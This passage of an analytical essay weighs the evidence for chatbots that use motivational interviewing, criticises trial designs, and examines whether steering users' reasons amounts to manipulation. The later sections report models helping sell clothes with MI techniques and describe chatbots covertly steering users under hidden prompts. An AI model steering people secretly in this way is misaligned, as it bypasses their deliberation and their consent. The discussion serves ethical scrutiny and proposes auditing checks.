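| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

MI works better than doing nothing, but most of the advantage soon disappears. Even the early effect of 0.48 is uncertain, since it comes from six trials with 471 people and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.89. In the 2011 edition of the review, *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse*, the early effect was 0.79. The later effects hardly changed between editions.

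MI had no detectable advantage at any point over other active treatments, such as an educational programme about drugs. Its most lasting advantage was over assessment and feedback, where people received reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling. Those two figures of 0.24 are the only substance-use results that Cochrane rates as moderately certain. It rates the rest as low or very low certainty, partly because 69 of the 93 trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

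Cochrane's finding is much less favorable to MI than that of the older review of 72 studies, four-fifths of which found MI better than traditional advice. Counting the studies that favored MI ignores how large each one was and how much difference MI made. In the Cochrane review, MI did about as well as "usual treatment", which included advice to stop, screening results and leaflets.

The review also found that, compared with no treatment, MI reduced people's substance use for a while but made no detectable difference to their readiness to change (0.05). The readiness figure comes from only five trials and has very low certainty. But if it is right, MI changed behaviour without detectably changing one of the standard measures of motivation, which is awkward for the theory that it works through motivation. Chatbot studies that measure only readiness could then miss a real effect on behaviour,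 or report progress where there is none.

Smoking is the habit that MI chatbots most often address. *Efficacy of Motivational Interviewing and Brief Interventions on tobacco use* reviews 12 randomised trials with healthy adults, only six of which used MI. Others used brief advice, or counselling about the harm smoking does to smokers and other people, so the review is a better guide to short interventions in general than to MI.

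Results from poorer countries are mixed. *Motivational interviewing for substance use among adults in low- and middle-income countries* (Adams, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found improvements in six of 11 studies. One of the reviewers is Stephen Rollnick, who co-developed MI. Some of the programmes combined MI with cognitive behavioural therapy or other treatments, so it is again hard to say what MI contributed.

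A chatbot that worked as well as human counsellors would therefore probably have a small benefit over no help, one that shrank within months, and little or no benefit over other kinds of help.

### Behaviour or fidelity, but not both

By early 2025, there was almost no evidence on whether chatbots meet even this standard. Of the 15 studies that Karve and colleagues reviewed, only three were randomised trials. All three compared an MI chatbot for smokers with one that used another style, and measured outcomes such as intention to quit and ratings of the chatbot. None of the 15 measured long-term behaviour.

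Karve and colleagues count five studies with behavioural outcomes in one place and three with significant changes in behaviour in another. They name the same three studies both times, and none holds up well as evidence that MI by chatbot changes behaviour:

- The first is He and colleagues' 2022 comparison of two versions of Roby. Its outcome was intention to quit, which is not behaviour.
- The second had 11 participants who wanted to improve their fitness and diet. The review credits it with more requests for help to quit smoking, which is hard to square with its subject.
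- The third is the Woebot pilot, which did record less substance use, but without a control group.

According to the review's summary table, none of the six studies that checked fidelity in some way had a behavioural outcome. The three studies with behavioural outcomes did not formally check whether the chatbot followed MI, so they did not establish that the people whose behaviour seemed to change had received MI.

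### The Hong Kong trial

A much larger trial appeared in May 2026. *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) describes it as the first pragmatic trial (one run under everyday conditions) of an automated MI chatbot in routine primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 627 adults aged 45 to 75 at three Hong Kong health centres to usual care, either alone or with 12 weeks of the chatbot. All the participants had, or were at risk of, high blood pressure or diabetes.

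After 12 weeks, the chatbot group was ahead by 576 MET-minutes of physical activity a week and 0.27 portions of fruit and vegetables a day. One MET is the energy a person uses sitting still, and MET-minutes are an activity's METs multiplied by the minutes spent on it. The usual questionnaire counts walking as 3.3 METs, so the gain in activity is equivalent to about 175 minutes of extra walking a week, or 25 minutes a day. The gain in fruit and vegetables is about two portions a week.

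The chatbot group also scored higher on "committed action", a psychological measure of whether people keep up behaviour that serves their goals. The researchers report that the effects were still present at nine months and that no serious adverse events occurred.

It isn't certain that people really walked an extra 25 minutes a day, or that MI was the reason. An increase that large would be impressive for an app that costs little to run.

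The analysis includes 460 of the 627 people, so 27% are missing. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but that may change if different kinds of people drop out of each.

Suppose that each group has 100 people and the chatbot does nothing. In both groups, 40 people become more active by 1,500 MET-minutes a week and 60 do not change, so the average gain is 600 in each. In the chatbot group, 30 of the unchanged people are embarrassed by their lack of progress and ignore the final questionnaire. In the other group, 24 people drop out at random. Again, 27% of all participants are missing. The average gain among those who remain is 857 in the chatbot group and still 600 in the other, so a useless chatbot appears to add 257 MET-minutes a week, nearly half of the reported effect.

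The example is invented, and dropout in Hong Kong may have been less selective. If both groups were missing the same share of people and the chatbot had no effect on those people, the average effect across everyone would be about 420 MET-minutes, which would still be worthwhile. The researchers call their analysis "modified intention-to-treat". A full intention-to-treat analysis would count everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the app.

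MedPath's *Health in Mobile*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a self-report questionnaire for physical activity and another for eating. The trial was open-label, so participants knew which group they were in. Those who had spent 12 weeks answering an app's questions about exercise also knew which answers would count as success. Someone who reports a daily 20-minute walk as 45 minutes adds 578 MET-minutes a week to their reported total. It is unlikely that everyone in the chatbot group exaggerated that much, but a smaller exaggeration could account for part of the difference between the groups.

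Blood pressure is harder to exaggerate. Among participants with hypertension, the upper reading fell by 5 mmHg relative to usual care, which would matter to their health. But this finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a good result. Blood pressure was also not one of the registered outcomes.

The researchers also describe a strong effect in another subgroup, people who were inactive at the start, but at 537 MET-minutes it is slightly smaller than the average for everyone, so it adds little. They suggest a dose–response relationship because people who used the chatbot as intended gained more. This is weak evidence, since people who keep up with a health app for 12 weeks are probably also better at keeping up with exercise.

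The trial began on 3 April 2023, but the researchers didn't register it until 29 June. The entry lists 12 primary outcomes, all with a time frame of nine months. If the treatment had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Outcomes such as exercise and general health are related, so the real chance is lower, but a single primary outcome would have kept it at 5%.

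The trial's registry entry listed physical activity and eating as outcomes, but not committed action. The first outcome listed was a ladder on which people rate their readiness to change, and the trial's abstract does not report a result for it. The entry also gives a target of 1,600 participants but an enrolment of 461. The activity result could still be right, but it is less convincing than if the researchers had named physical activity in advance as the single main outcome.

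**The nine-month claim.** According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Health in Mobile for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, another copy of the entry, the comparison group was a waiting list that would start using the app once the first group had finished. If they started after 12 weeks, both groups would have used the app by nine months, and nobody would be left for a fair comparison. If they waited until after the nine-month questionnaire, the claim that the effects lasted would be much stronger. (The same page gives the masking as "double blind", which cannot be right for a trial that the researchers themselves call open-label.)

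The app offered short conversations with health messages and questions for reflection. Users replied through multiple-choice questions, according to BiotechHunter's *Health in Mobile for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, so like users of the scripted exercise coach, they could only pick prewritten answers. The largest trial of an MI chatbot therefore tested a rather limited form of MI, and its result may not apply to fully generative chatbots like MIBot, which might do better or worse.

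The comparison also doesn't show whether the MI itself had any effect, because one group got 12 weeks of messages about their health and the other got nothing extra. Reminders, information and the feeling that somebody is keeping track could all make people walk more.

Other digital programmes suggest this is a serious possibility. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of chatbots with all kinds of designs. The most common theoretical basis was cognitive behavioural therapy, not MI. Of 120 comparisons of health behaviour, 82% favoured the chatbot, though only 36% showed a moderate or large effect and only 14 of the studies were randomised trials. The review also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which chatbots in general increased physical activity and fruit and vegetable consumption, the same two behaviours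 that improved in Hong Kong.

A simple questionnaire can have a similar effect on diet. *Effectiveness of the Components of a Digital Multiple Health Behavior Change Intervention* reports a trial of Coach, a programme for people who look for help online. Letting people assess their own habits and see feedback added 0.17 portions of fruit and vegetables a day after two months, while the Hong Kong chatbot added 0.27 after three. The trials had different participants and comparison groups, but their results differ by only a tenth of a portion, so MI could have added little.

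The activity result is harder to explain this way, because none of Coach's components had a consistent effect on exercise. The Hong Kong chatbot might have done something Coach did not, or more of its effect might have come from dropout and self-report.

Finally, both main outcomes involve doing more of something. Someone can eat an extra apple every day and still want biscuits as much as ever. The registered questionnaire on eating also covers red meat and dining out, where an improvement could mean having less, so the researchers may have data closer to the shopper's case. But eating less meat would not show that people wanted it less.

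### Readier to be vaccinated, for a while

A smaller trial, also in Hong Kong, used a better comparison group and had less encouraging results. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to two groups. For five weeks, 91 of them worked through weekly lessons about the virus, the vaccines and the government's efforts, and discussed each one with Auricle, an MI-based chatbot. The other 86 received weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government websites on the same subjects. Both groups also took weekly quizzes.

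The main outcome was a hesitancy score from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean less hesitancy. The researchers also asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how ready they were to be vaccinated.

| Average score | Before | Just after | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitancy scale, chatbot and lessons | 30.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| Hesitancy scale, links | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
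| Readiness, chatbot and lessons | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Readiness, links | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The change in hesitancy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Readiness was higher in the chatbot group just after the programme (*p* = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). By three months the difference was no longer significant, and by six months it had almost disappeared. The chatbot group's trust in the government also rose at first, from 41 to 56 out of 100, but fell to 47 by three months.

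Even the short-lived gain is hard to attribute to MI, because the chatbot came with lessons that people given the links did not get. Research assistants also messaged and phoned people in the chatbot group to encourage them. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed what they call the "30% top outliers", which could greatly affect a result so close to the limit. They report that a second analysis, using only people with complete data, supported their findings.

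The sample was also unusual. "Hesitant" included people who had accepted vaccination only because of a government, school or employer mandate, and 79% of participants had already had three doses. One told the interviewers they would consider another dose only if the government required it. MI can do little when someone sees no need for the change. The trial did not use vaccination as an outcome, so it belongs with the studies of attitudes.

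A chatbot's own ratings may overstate how ready people are. People rated their readiness from 0 to 10 at the end of conversations with Auricle, and the average rose from 6.0 to 7.5 over the five weeks. On the researchers' questionnaire, the same group averaged 2.7 before the programme and 4.5 after it. People seem to have rated themselves about three points higher to the chatbot than to the researchers. Some of the gap may be because Auricle asked just after a lesson and a conversation in favour of vaccines, and because people who had stopped using it gave no rating. But a developer who saw only the chatbot's figures would have thought that most users were nearly ready.

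Researchers can count vaccinations instead. 2 Minute Medicine's *A hybrid chatbot to promote pneumococcal vaccination among older adults* summarises a third Hong Kong trial, in which a chatbot that tailored its messages to people's readiness led to more vaccinations than a standard chatbot. The trial did not test MI, but it counted what people actually did. The three randomised trials that Karve and colleagues reviewed also gave their comparison groups a chatbot, but they had no such count.

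### Trials still to report

The next substantial evidence on smoking may come from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). DecenTrialz's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* lists a trial of 440 smokers in two groups at two sites. Each participant takes part for six months, and the trial was listed as still recruiting in October 2025. Participants must smoke at least one cigarette a day and must not be using nicotine replacement or attending another programme.

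Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, explain how the team built its chatbot, TAMI. They used counselling transcripts and Facebook posts to train it to recognise change talk, and Reddit posts to help it recognise topics. Decision trees determine its replies. It covers 12 themed sessions, on subjects such as the benefits of quitting and setting a quit date. In a pilot trial, 39 smokers used TAMI for six months, choosing how often it sent them reminders. Nine of them described the experience in interviews. They liked the anonymity and the reminders, but complained of technical glitches and of a chatbot that misunderstood them. (The paper gives the size of the pilot's control group as 421, which looks like a misprint beside a chatbot group of 39.)

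A trial of 440 people can detect only a fairly large effect on quitting. If 10% of the comparison group quit, nearly 20% of the chatbot group would have to quit for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A null result would therefore not rule out a modest benefit. A positive result would not show whether the MI chatbot was what helped, because the programme also includes education about quitting aids and a personal quit plan. MIBot's developers plan a trial against a simpler digital programme, which may come closer to isolating the effect of the conversation.

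### A trial that could isolate MI

To find out what MI contributes, researchers need to give it to some people and withhold it from others while keeping everything else the same. Coach's developers used a suitable method, called a factorial trial, in which researchers switch each component on or off at random for each person. For people who want to spend less time on a shopping app, two components would be enough:

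| Group | Conversation | Practical help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MI | Silencing alerts and planning evenings |
| 2 | MI | None |
| 3 | Equally long and friendly, without MI | Silencing alerts and planning evenings |
| 4 | Equally long and friendly, without MI | None |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 gives the effect of motivational interviewing, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 gives the effect of practical help. Both comparisons use data from every participant in the four groups. A fifth group without a chatbot would show whether any of the four chatbot conditions is better than no chatbot.

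The conversation without MI is the hardest part to design. In Brown and colleagues' study, smokers gained nearly as much confidence from five questions as from questions with reflections, so the comparison chatbot must not ask people why they want to change. It could ask about their day and show interest in the answers. Raters who do not know which version they are reading should then score a sample of both for their use of MI. If the scores are close, the trial has not tested MI.

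Trials with human counsellors have not settled the question mainly because they have been too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference *d* between two equal groups, a trial needs about 15.7 / *d*² people in each group.

| Effect to detect | Where it comes from | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | MI against no treatment, just after | 68 |
| 0.20 | MI against no treatment, short term | 393 |
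| 0.08 | MI against another active treatment, medium term | 2,453 |

A trial with 460 people in two equal groups can reliably detect an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than three times the difference of 0.08 between MI and other active treatments in Cochrane's review. To detect 0.08, researchers would need about 4,900 people with complete results, or 6,700 if they lost as many as the Hong Kong trial did. Hiring counsellors for that many people would be very expensive, but a chatbot can hold thousands of extra conversations at little cost. A chatbot trial could therefore answer whether MI works better than other active treatments, which trials with human counsellors have left open for decades. Even an effect as small as 0.08 might be worth having if a chatbot can deliver it cheaply.

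For the shopping app, the main outcome could be the number of visits in the sixth month, taken from the phone's records. Smokers could take a breath test for carbon monoxide. Another check after a year would show whether the effect had faded, as it tends to with human counsellors.

Researchers should count people who stop using the chatbot in their assigned group, and should still collect their phone records or breath tests. They should expect many people to stop or never start. *Effectiveness of the Components of a Digital Multiple Health Behavior Intervention* reports a factorial trial of Buddy, a programme for students, in which a third of those given the motivational material never opened it. If a third of the MI group never start a conversation, the average effect will be a third smaller than the effect on those who do, and the trial will need more than twice as many people to detect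 it.

Participants will know that they are talking to a chatbot, but they do not need to know which version the researchers favour. The consent form can say that the trial compares two kinds of conversation.

The trial should also include the separate ratings of craving and of how much good the habit does, to help explain the result. If MI reduced craving as well as visits, it would have helped people to want less, whereas a drop in visits alone would mean it had helped them to act against a desire they still had. If people given practical help cut down just as much without MI, the shopper's chatbot could skip the questions about her reasons and offer to silence the alerts.

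## Judging whether the person's autonomy was respected

A successful trial would show that the conversation got people to open the shopping app less often, but not whether they changed their own minds or the chatbot changed their minds for them. Critics raised the same doubt about human counsellors decades before anyone built a chatbot for motivational interviewing.

### The manipulation objection

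The objection runs as follows:

1. People who argue for a position without feeling pushed tend to adopt it.
2. The counsellor selects which arguments the person voices.
3. The person usually does not know that the counsellor is selecting.
4. So the change may bypass the person's own deliberation.

Miller himself supplies the first premise in his 2012 paper on equipoise, where he says that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them "are likely to move in that direction", as long as nobody obviously coerces them. Someone with a gun to his head will say that he is going to change, but he will not come to believe it. The influence therefore depends on the person not feeling pressured, which is what worries the critics.

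Miller states this premise more strongly than the evidence supports. Counsellors can affect what clients say, but researchers have found only small correlations between what clients say and what they do later. This doesn't help defenders of MI much. If evoking has no effect, it manipulates nobody, but there is also no reason to use it. Even if the average effect is small, the conversation could also have affected a few people a lot.

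The second premise just describes the method, since MI trains counsellors to follow up change talk and let sustain talk pass. The third is harder to establish. In *Motivational Interviewing*, his 1994 article on ethics, Miller discusses three things people might mean when they call the method manipulative: that it changes behaviour, that it does so in people who have not asked to change, or that it works through processes that are "not immediately apparent". Every effective treatment changes behaviour, and the shopper who asks for help has asked to change. But the last could still apply to her, because she may know which way the chatbot is steering her without knowing that it does so by choosing which of her remarks to take up.

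The psychologist Jacqueline Withers replied to Miller in 1995 in a paper also titled *Motivational Interviewing*. She questioned whether MI raises any ethical problem that other psychological therapies do not, and suggested considering a therapy's goals separately from its means. Other therapists are also selective. A cognitive therapist, for example, decides which of a client's thoughts to question, but the client can hear the questioning and dispute it. Withers's distinction is useful because the objection is about means, so it can't be resolved by showing that the goal is good.

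In *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, Black and Helgason (2018) consider whether clinicians may use MI to steer dying patients towards telling their families that they are dying. They use T. M. Wilkinson's definition of manipulation as intentional conduct that infringes a person's autonomy "by subverting and insulting their decision-making powers". They suggest MI might do this by playing down good reasons against the outcome the counsellor favours, so that the patient decides without weighing them. A patient who has not spoken to her brother for years may have an excellent reason to keep quiet. The shopper's neglected reason might be that shopping is the only fun she has after work.

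The critics conclude only that the change *may* bypass deliberation. Black and Forsberg (2014), in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, ask whether hospital staff could use MI with bereaved relatives deciding about organ donation. They cannot guarantee that it would never be objectionably manipulative, but they still judge it permissible and propose trials in countries where the public widely supports donation. So the objection is a reason against using MI, but other reasons can outweigh it.

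### Selection in real conversations

Recordings from a Danish trial of treatment for drinkers aged 60 and over show the selection in practice. Maagaard and Nielsen (2025), in *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity*, transcribed ten of 341 recorded first meetings and analysed three in detail. Raters had scored the therapists' technique above or close to the recommended thresholds, so these were not examples of MI done badly.

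Niklas, a retired workman, told his therapist that his drinking bouts gave him "moral hangovers" because he felt he had let people down. She suggested that he could not be the person he wanted to be, and then that he was reaching inside himself for the resources to change. Niklas wasn't sure about putting it that way, because he loved aquavit. She acknowledged how much he liked the taste only after he said this. When she then described his calls to the clinic as a strategy he had found, he told her she was both right and wrong, and that he really missed the drink every few months.

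Another client, Olive, said that she would never drink so much again, and added that other people had probably said the same. The therapist interrupted her and told her that she was determined. Olive's doubt was sensible, and it could have led to a useful discussion of what she would do if she slipped. Earlier, the therapist had also spoken as if she were Olive, mentioning a sweet daughter "who I want to be a good mother for", and Olive mostly answered "yes".

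Maagaard and Nielsen chose the three conversations for their variety, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But the conversations support the second premise and suggest that it is too mild, because the therapists supplied new words as well as selecting among their clients' own. Niklas's case complicates the third premise, because he noticed when the therapist's version did not fit and said so. The objection applies better to Olive. Maagaard and Nielsen conclude that it becomes unclear whose story the client is telling and whose goals it serves.

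### Does the change fit the person's values?

In *Understanding motivational interviewing*, Miller tells a questioner that he sees no conflict with autonomy, because the motivations a counsellor draws out are the person's own.

Black and Helgason explain how this might protect a patient. If MI works by bringing out a contrast between how people live and what they deeply value, a patient who deep down does not want to tell her family will stay unmoved, however skilled the clinician. MI often fails even with proficient counsellors, which fits this account.

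Black and Helgason answer that the failures prove little, because MI could leave some people unmoved and still manipulate others. They add that it is hard to tell whether a change fitted someone's values without knowing those values beforehand, and a counsellor seldom knows them at a first meeting. This is harder still to judge in the Danish transcripts, because a motivation that the therapist put into words may not be the client's own.

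Ambivalence creates the biggest problem for this reply. MI is meant for people who are torn, and they have values on both sides. The shopper values her evenings and her drawing, which favour buying fewer clothes, but she also values having a treat after work, which favours buying more. A shop's chatbot that asked her what she loves about opening a parcel would also be drawing out her own motivations. So requiring the change to fit the person's values rules out very little in the cases where counsellors use MI.

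### Would the alternatives respect her more?

Defenders can also point out that every alternative has its faults. Black and Forsberg, in their later chapter on HIV care, think that MI may be better than the alternatives even if it is sometimes manipulative. Lecturing the shopper would treat her as someone who has not thought about her own life. When He and colleagues compared two versions of their chatbot Roby, smokers clearly preferred the MI version to the confrontational one. Doing nothing would leave the shopper with her sale alerts, whose designers don't ask her permission to influence her.

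An objector can reply that when somebody advises the shopper to delete the app, she at least knows that they are trying to influence her and can argue back. She may not examine a friendly conversation as closely. Smokers liked the MI version better, but this does not show that it respected their autonomy more.

Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, offer a way to settle such comparisons, though they are writing about doctors who need patients for medical trials. They hold that manipulation always counts against an action, and that it is justified only if the outcome is good and there is no ethically better way to get the same result.

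By this standard, comparing steering with the alternatives justifies it only in some cases. Black and Forsberg accept the risk of manipulation when clinicians steer people towards taking drugs that prevent HIV infection, because the drugs protect the patient and the community. They note that the risk depends on local attitudes, since steering will push fewer people against their wishes where most already favour the drugs. The shopper's habit endangers nobody, and the chatbot could show her how to silence the alerts without steering her reasons. If that works as well, the comparison doesn't justify steering her secretly.

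Steering a living person towards donating an organ would be wrong even though the donation could save a life. Zuckoff and Dew (2012), in *Research on MI in Equipoise*, adapted MI for people who had agreed to donate but still had doubts. They say the counsellor must welcome a decision to withdraw as much as a firmer resolve to go ahead. The donor is the one who undergoes the surgery, and donors with remaining doubts tend to do worse afterwards, physically and psychologically. A counsellor who talked someone past those doubts could do harm that better deliberation would have prevented.

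### Is it enough that she decides?

The person makes the decision, whatever the counsellor says. Miller calls autonomy a fact, not something a practitioner can give. He is right that no chatbot can make the shopper put her phone in the kitchen, and Niklas's objections show that clients can exercise their autonomy during a session.

But a person can keep the final say and still be manipulated. In an example from Mandava and Millum, a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks her for a donation. She donates because she feels bad about taking something for nothing, although on reflection she would reject that as a reason to give. Mandava and Millum call this motivational manipulation. They think that her consent is valid, because she understood the request and could have walked on, but that he still disrespected her autonomy.

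They contrast this with persuasion, in which one person shows another how an action connects with reasons the other already has. For example, Elizabeth respects Miguel's autonomy when she persuades him to join her on a ten-mile run by reminding him that he has signed up for a marathon next month.

MI can resemble either case. If the shopper promises to stay off the app because she misses drawing, the chatbot has done roughly what Elizabeth did. If she promises because the chatbot has listened so patiently for 20 minutes that refusing would feel rude, she is like the woman with the flower. She might type the same sentence in both cases, and a rater would code it as commitment each time.

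### Does her consent settle it?

When a shopper has asked for help wanting less, the best reply to the charge of manipulation is that the shopper consented. Black and Helgason would allow a clinician to steer a patient towards disclosure if the clinician is open about aims and methods and the patient agrees, but they are not certain that consent would make any resulting manipulation permissible.

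Their doubt has some force, because people commonly agree to an aim without knowing the method. A shopper who hears "I'd like to help you shop less" knows where the conversation is going, but not that the chatbot will ask for examples of what bothers her and none of what she enjoys. A further complication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, is that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation makes consent invalid but agree far less about which kinds of influence are manipulative.

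Even so, the shopper consented before the steering started, so the steering cannot have produced her consent. She is like a smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes. The friend interferes with what the smoker does next week, but on the smoker's instructions. According to Mandava and Millum, the problem with motivational manipulation is that it makes someone's decision less rational without that person's consent. This suggests that earlier consent can change what kind of influence the steering is.

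The customer who wanted help with her budget has given no such consent. If the chatbot hides from her that it is trying to make her like clothes less, this is closer to what Mandava and Millum call deceptive manipulation, which they think does invalidate whatever she agrees to.

### Three accounts of autonomy

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a desire someone's own. Philosophers have proposed several, which lead to different conclusions about the shopper.

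The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called the first a first-order desire and the second a second-order desire, and held that people act freely when they act on the desires they want to act on. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the ability to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The shopper who says "I want to want less" is stating a second-order desire. If the pull of the app weakens, her desires move closer to the ones she wants to have, and on this account she becomes more autonomous.

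A conversation can change second-order desires too. The budgeting customer enjoyed shopping and did not mind enjoying it. After a month of questions about what worries her, she may wish she enjoyed it less. She would then endorse the change, but only because of the chatbot. To address this problem, Dworkin required that the endorsement itself be free of manipulation. That seems right, but nobody can then use his account to find out whether the chatbot manipulated her, since they would have to know that already.

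John Christman argued in the early 1990s that a desire is a person's own if she would not resist the process that formed it once she paid attention to that process, provided that she is thinking clearly and not deceiving herself. The shopper could be pleased that the app no longer tempts her and still reject the way the chatbot brought this about. The weakness of this test is that its result depends on how much influence a person will tolerate. Someone who hates any influence might object to a fair conversation, while someone easygoing might accept a manipulative one.

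On a third account, whether the person's autonomy was respected depends on whether she could weigh the considerations that matter to her. Black and Helgason's version of the objection relies on this standard. It does not depend on how she feels afterwards, which is an advantage if the chatbot can influence her feelings. But nobody deliberates perfectly, so an auditor would have to decide how much distortion is too much. She may also have finished deliberating before she opened the chatbot.

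The table applies the three accounts to four invented versions of her case.

| What happened | Endorsed by higher-order desires? | Process accepted? | Deliberation undistorted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thought it over for weeks, asked to want less, and knew how the chatbot would steer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She asked on impulse. The chatbot never let her discuss what she would lose, and she does not mind when she finds out | Yes | Yes | No |
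| She asked for a budget. The chatbot steered her secretly, and she likes the result but resents the method | Yes for Frankfurt, no for Dworkin | No | No |
| She weighed both sides evenly and chose to spend less. She also lost her pleasure in clothes, which she had wanted to keep | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

A person may want to do less of something and still want to enjoy it. If a chatbot built to weaken her desire also takes away the enjoyment, it has gone beyond what she chose, however fairly it conducted the conversation.

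The accounts agree about the first version, which a well-designed chatbot should aim for. In the third version, the customer's satisfaction afterwards is the least trustworthy evidence because the steering may have caused it, yet an operator that secretly steered its customers would probably cite it first.

### What changes when a chatbot does it

Some researchers see MI as a protection against manipulation by chatbots. According to Radboud University, Başar, one of the researchers behind Roby, worried that chatbots could manipulate or harm people who ask for advice on smoking or sex. Başar therefore designed conversations that follow expert strategies, so that the chatbot helps people reflect on their own motivations. This should be safer than letting a language model respond without a set strategy, but the structure protects people only if its designers chose the goal fairly and told people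 what it was.

Hidden instructions make the third premise of the objection more likely to be true. A client can ask a counsellor what she is trying to do and learn something from her expression, but the shopper cannot see the chatbot's prompt, and the chatbot may be instructed not to reveal it. An auditor with access can read the prompt, whereas nobody could directly inspect Carl Rogers's unconscious preferences. But the auditor could still miss a bias that the model acquired in training.

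A chatbot's operator may also have something to gain. Kong and Moon began their study partly because they feared that people would direct language models to use MI for harmful ends. None of the five models they tested refused to help sell clothes. A human counsellor given a sales target could refuse or resign, but a chatbot will usually follow its instructions unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

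Small faults in questioning become serious when a chatbot has many users. Suppose a way of asking questions leads 2% of people to give up something they would have kept after proper reflection. A counsellor who sees 50 clients a year would do this to one of them, while a chatbot with a million users would do it to 20,000, all in the same direction. The chatbot's operator can also test different wordings and keep the ones that produce the most change talk. Ali and colleagues use the share of change talk as one of four measures of MIBot, which is harmless when researchers are describing a conversation with smokers. But if a developer trained a model to raise that share, the model would learn to avoid the subjects on which people defend their habits, which is the selection the critics object to.

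The chatbot is also available at eleven at night, when a counsellor has gone home and the shopper is tired, and it can bring up her drawing for the fortieth time without tiring. This is partly an advantage, since a tired counsellor is more likely to start lecturing. But the shopper cannot end an argument with the chatbot by wearing it out, as people often do with each other.

Finally, a nurse or psychologist who manipulates a client may face a complaint and lose the right to practise. A chatbot has no licence, so any duty of care has to fall on its operator, and a shop or a general app company may never have accepted one.

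Experiments suggest that chatbots can change what people think, at least for a time. In the Hong Kong vaccine trial, for example, people who had lessons along with the MI chatbot came to trust the government more, but most of that increase later faded. Newer models may well be more persuasive.

### Checks an auditor could run

Each account of autonomy requires different evidence, some of which an independent auditor could collect. None of the checks proposed below would be enough on its own.

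The chatbot should tell the shopper what goal it is working towards, who chose that goal and how it will steer the conversation. It might say, "You asked to feel less drawn to the app. I'll ask more about your reasons for changing than about what you enjoy. Is that all right?" The auditor can compare this statement with the hidden prompt, and then with a sample of conversations, to check whether the chatbot steers the shopper more than it disclosed.

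An operator could also test whether its results depend on people not knowing the chatbot's method. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its users both the goal and the method, and tell the rest only the goal. If the chatbot works equally well for both groups, its results don't depend on hiding the method. If it works much worse for those told the method, the results may depend on people not knowing, which would be a problem, though the announcement might also have irritated people or made the conversation stilted.

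Disclosure does not always protect a person's autonomy. In the flower example, the passer-by could see what the man was doing and still paid. People also tend to agree to notices without reading them, so the auditor should ask some users a day later what they think the chatbot was trying to do.

A week after the conversation, the auditor could show the shopper a coded transcript that marks each of her remarks as for or against the change and indicates which ones the chatbot followed up on. In the conversation scored earlier, she would see that the chatbot had favoured her reasons for change. The auditor would then ask whether she minds, whether anything important went undiscussed, and whether she still wants the change. This comes close to Christman's test, because she is examining how the conversation was conducted.

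Software could code the transcript, but she should be able to correct the results, since even the program that Ali refined often gave different codes from human raters. Somebody other than the chatbot should ask her the questions, because people may be reluctant to criticise it directly to it. Reading the transcript could also steer her again, because it repeats her reasons for change. To offset this, the auditor can begin by asking what she would miss if she changed.

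The conversation may still have produced her approval, which is the difficulty Dworkin's account ran into. A sample can also miss people who object. If the auditor shows transcripts to 100 randomly chosen users and none of them objects, up to 3% of all users could still object. For a service with a million users, that is 30,000 people.

An auditor could test whether a chatbot respects autonomy by having it try to evoke opposite wishes in similar people. If motivational interviewing works only where the change fits a person's values, a chatbot that can move people one way should be less able to move similar people the other way. The auditor could recruit people who are torn about something harmless, such as whether to follow the news every day. Half would talk to a version that steers towards more news and half to a version that steers towards less. If both groups rate their wish to follow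 the news at 5 out of 10 beforehand and finish at 6 and 4, the two-point gap comes from the direction the auditor picked. With about 175 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

A large gap would show that the chatbot can move people either way, so the operator could no longer say that it only brings out what people already want. It would not prove manipulation, because people who are torn have real reasons on both sides, and each version may have drawn on some of them. The auditor could learn more by asking participants about their values a week in advance and then looking for people who moved against what they had said.

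A small gap could also be misleading, because the model's training might make it resist one of the two goals, as the models in Kong and Moon's study usually did with cigarettes. The chatbot would then appear less powerful than it is. People's views on the news may also be easier or harder to shift than their love of clothes. Testing the reverse goal on heavy shoppers would avoid that problem, but trying to make them want to shop more would be wrong. Using simulated shoppers would prevent the harm, but ordinary simulated clients agree to almost anything.

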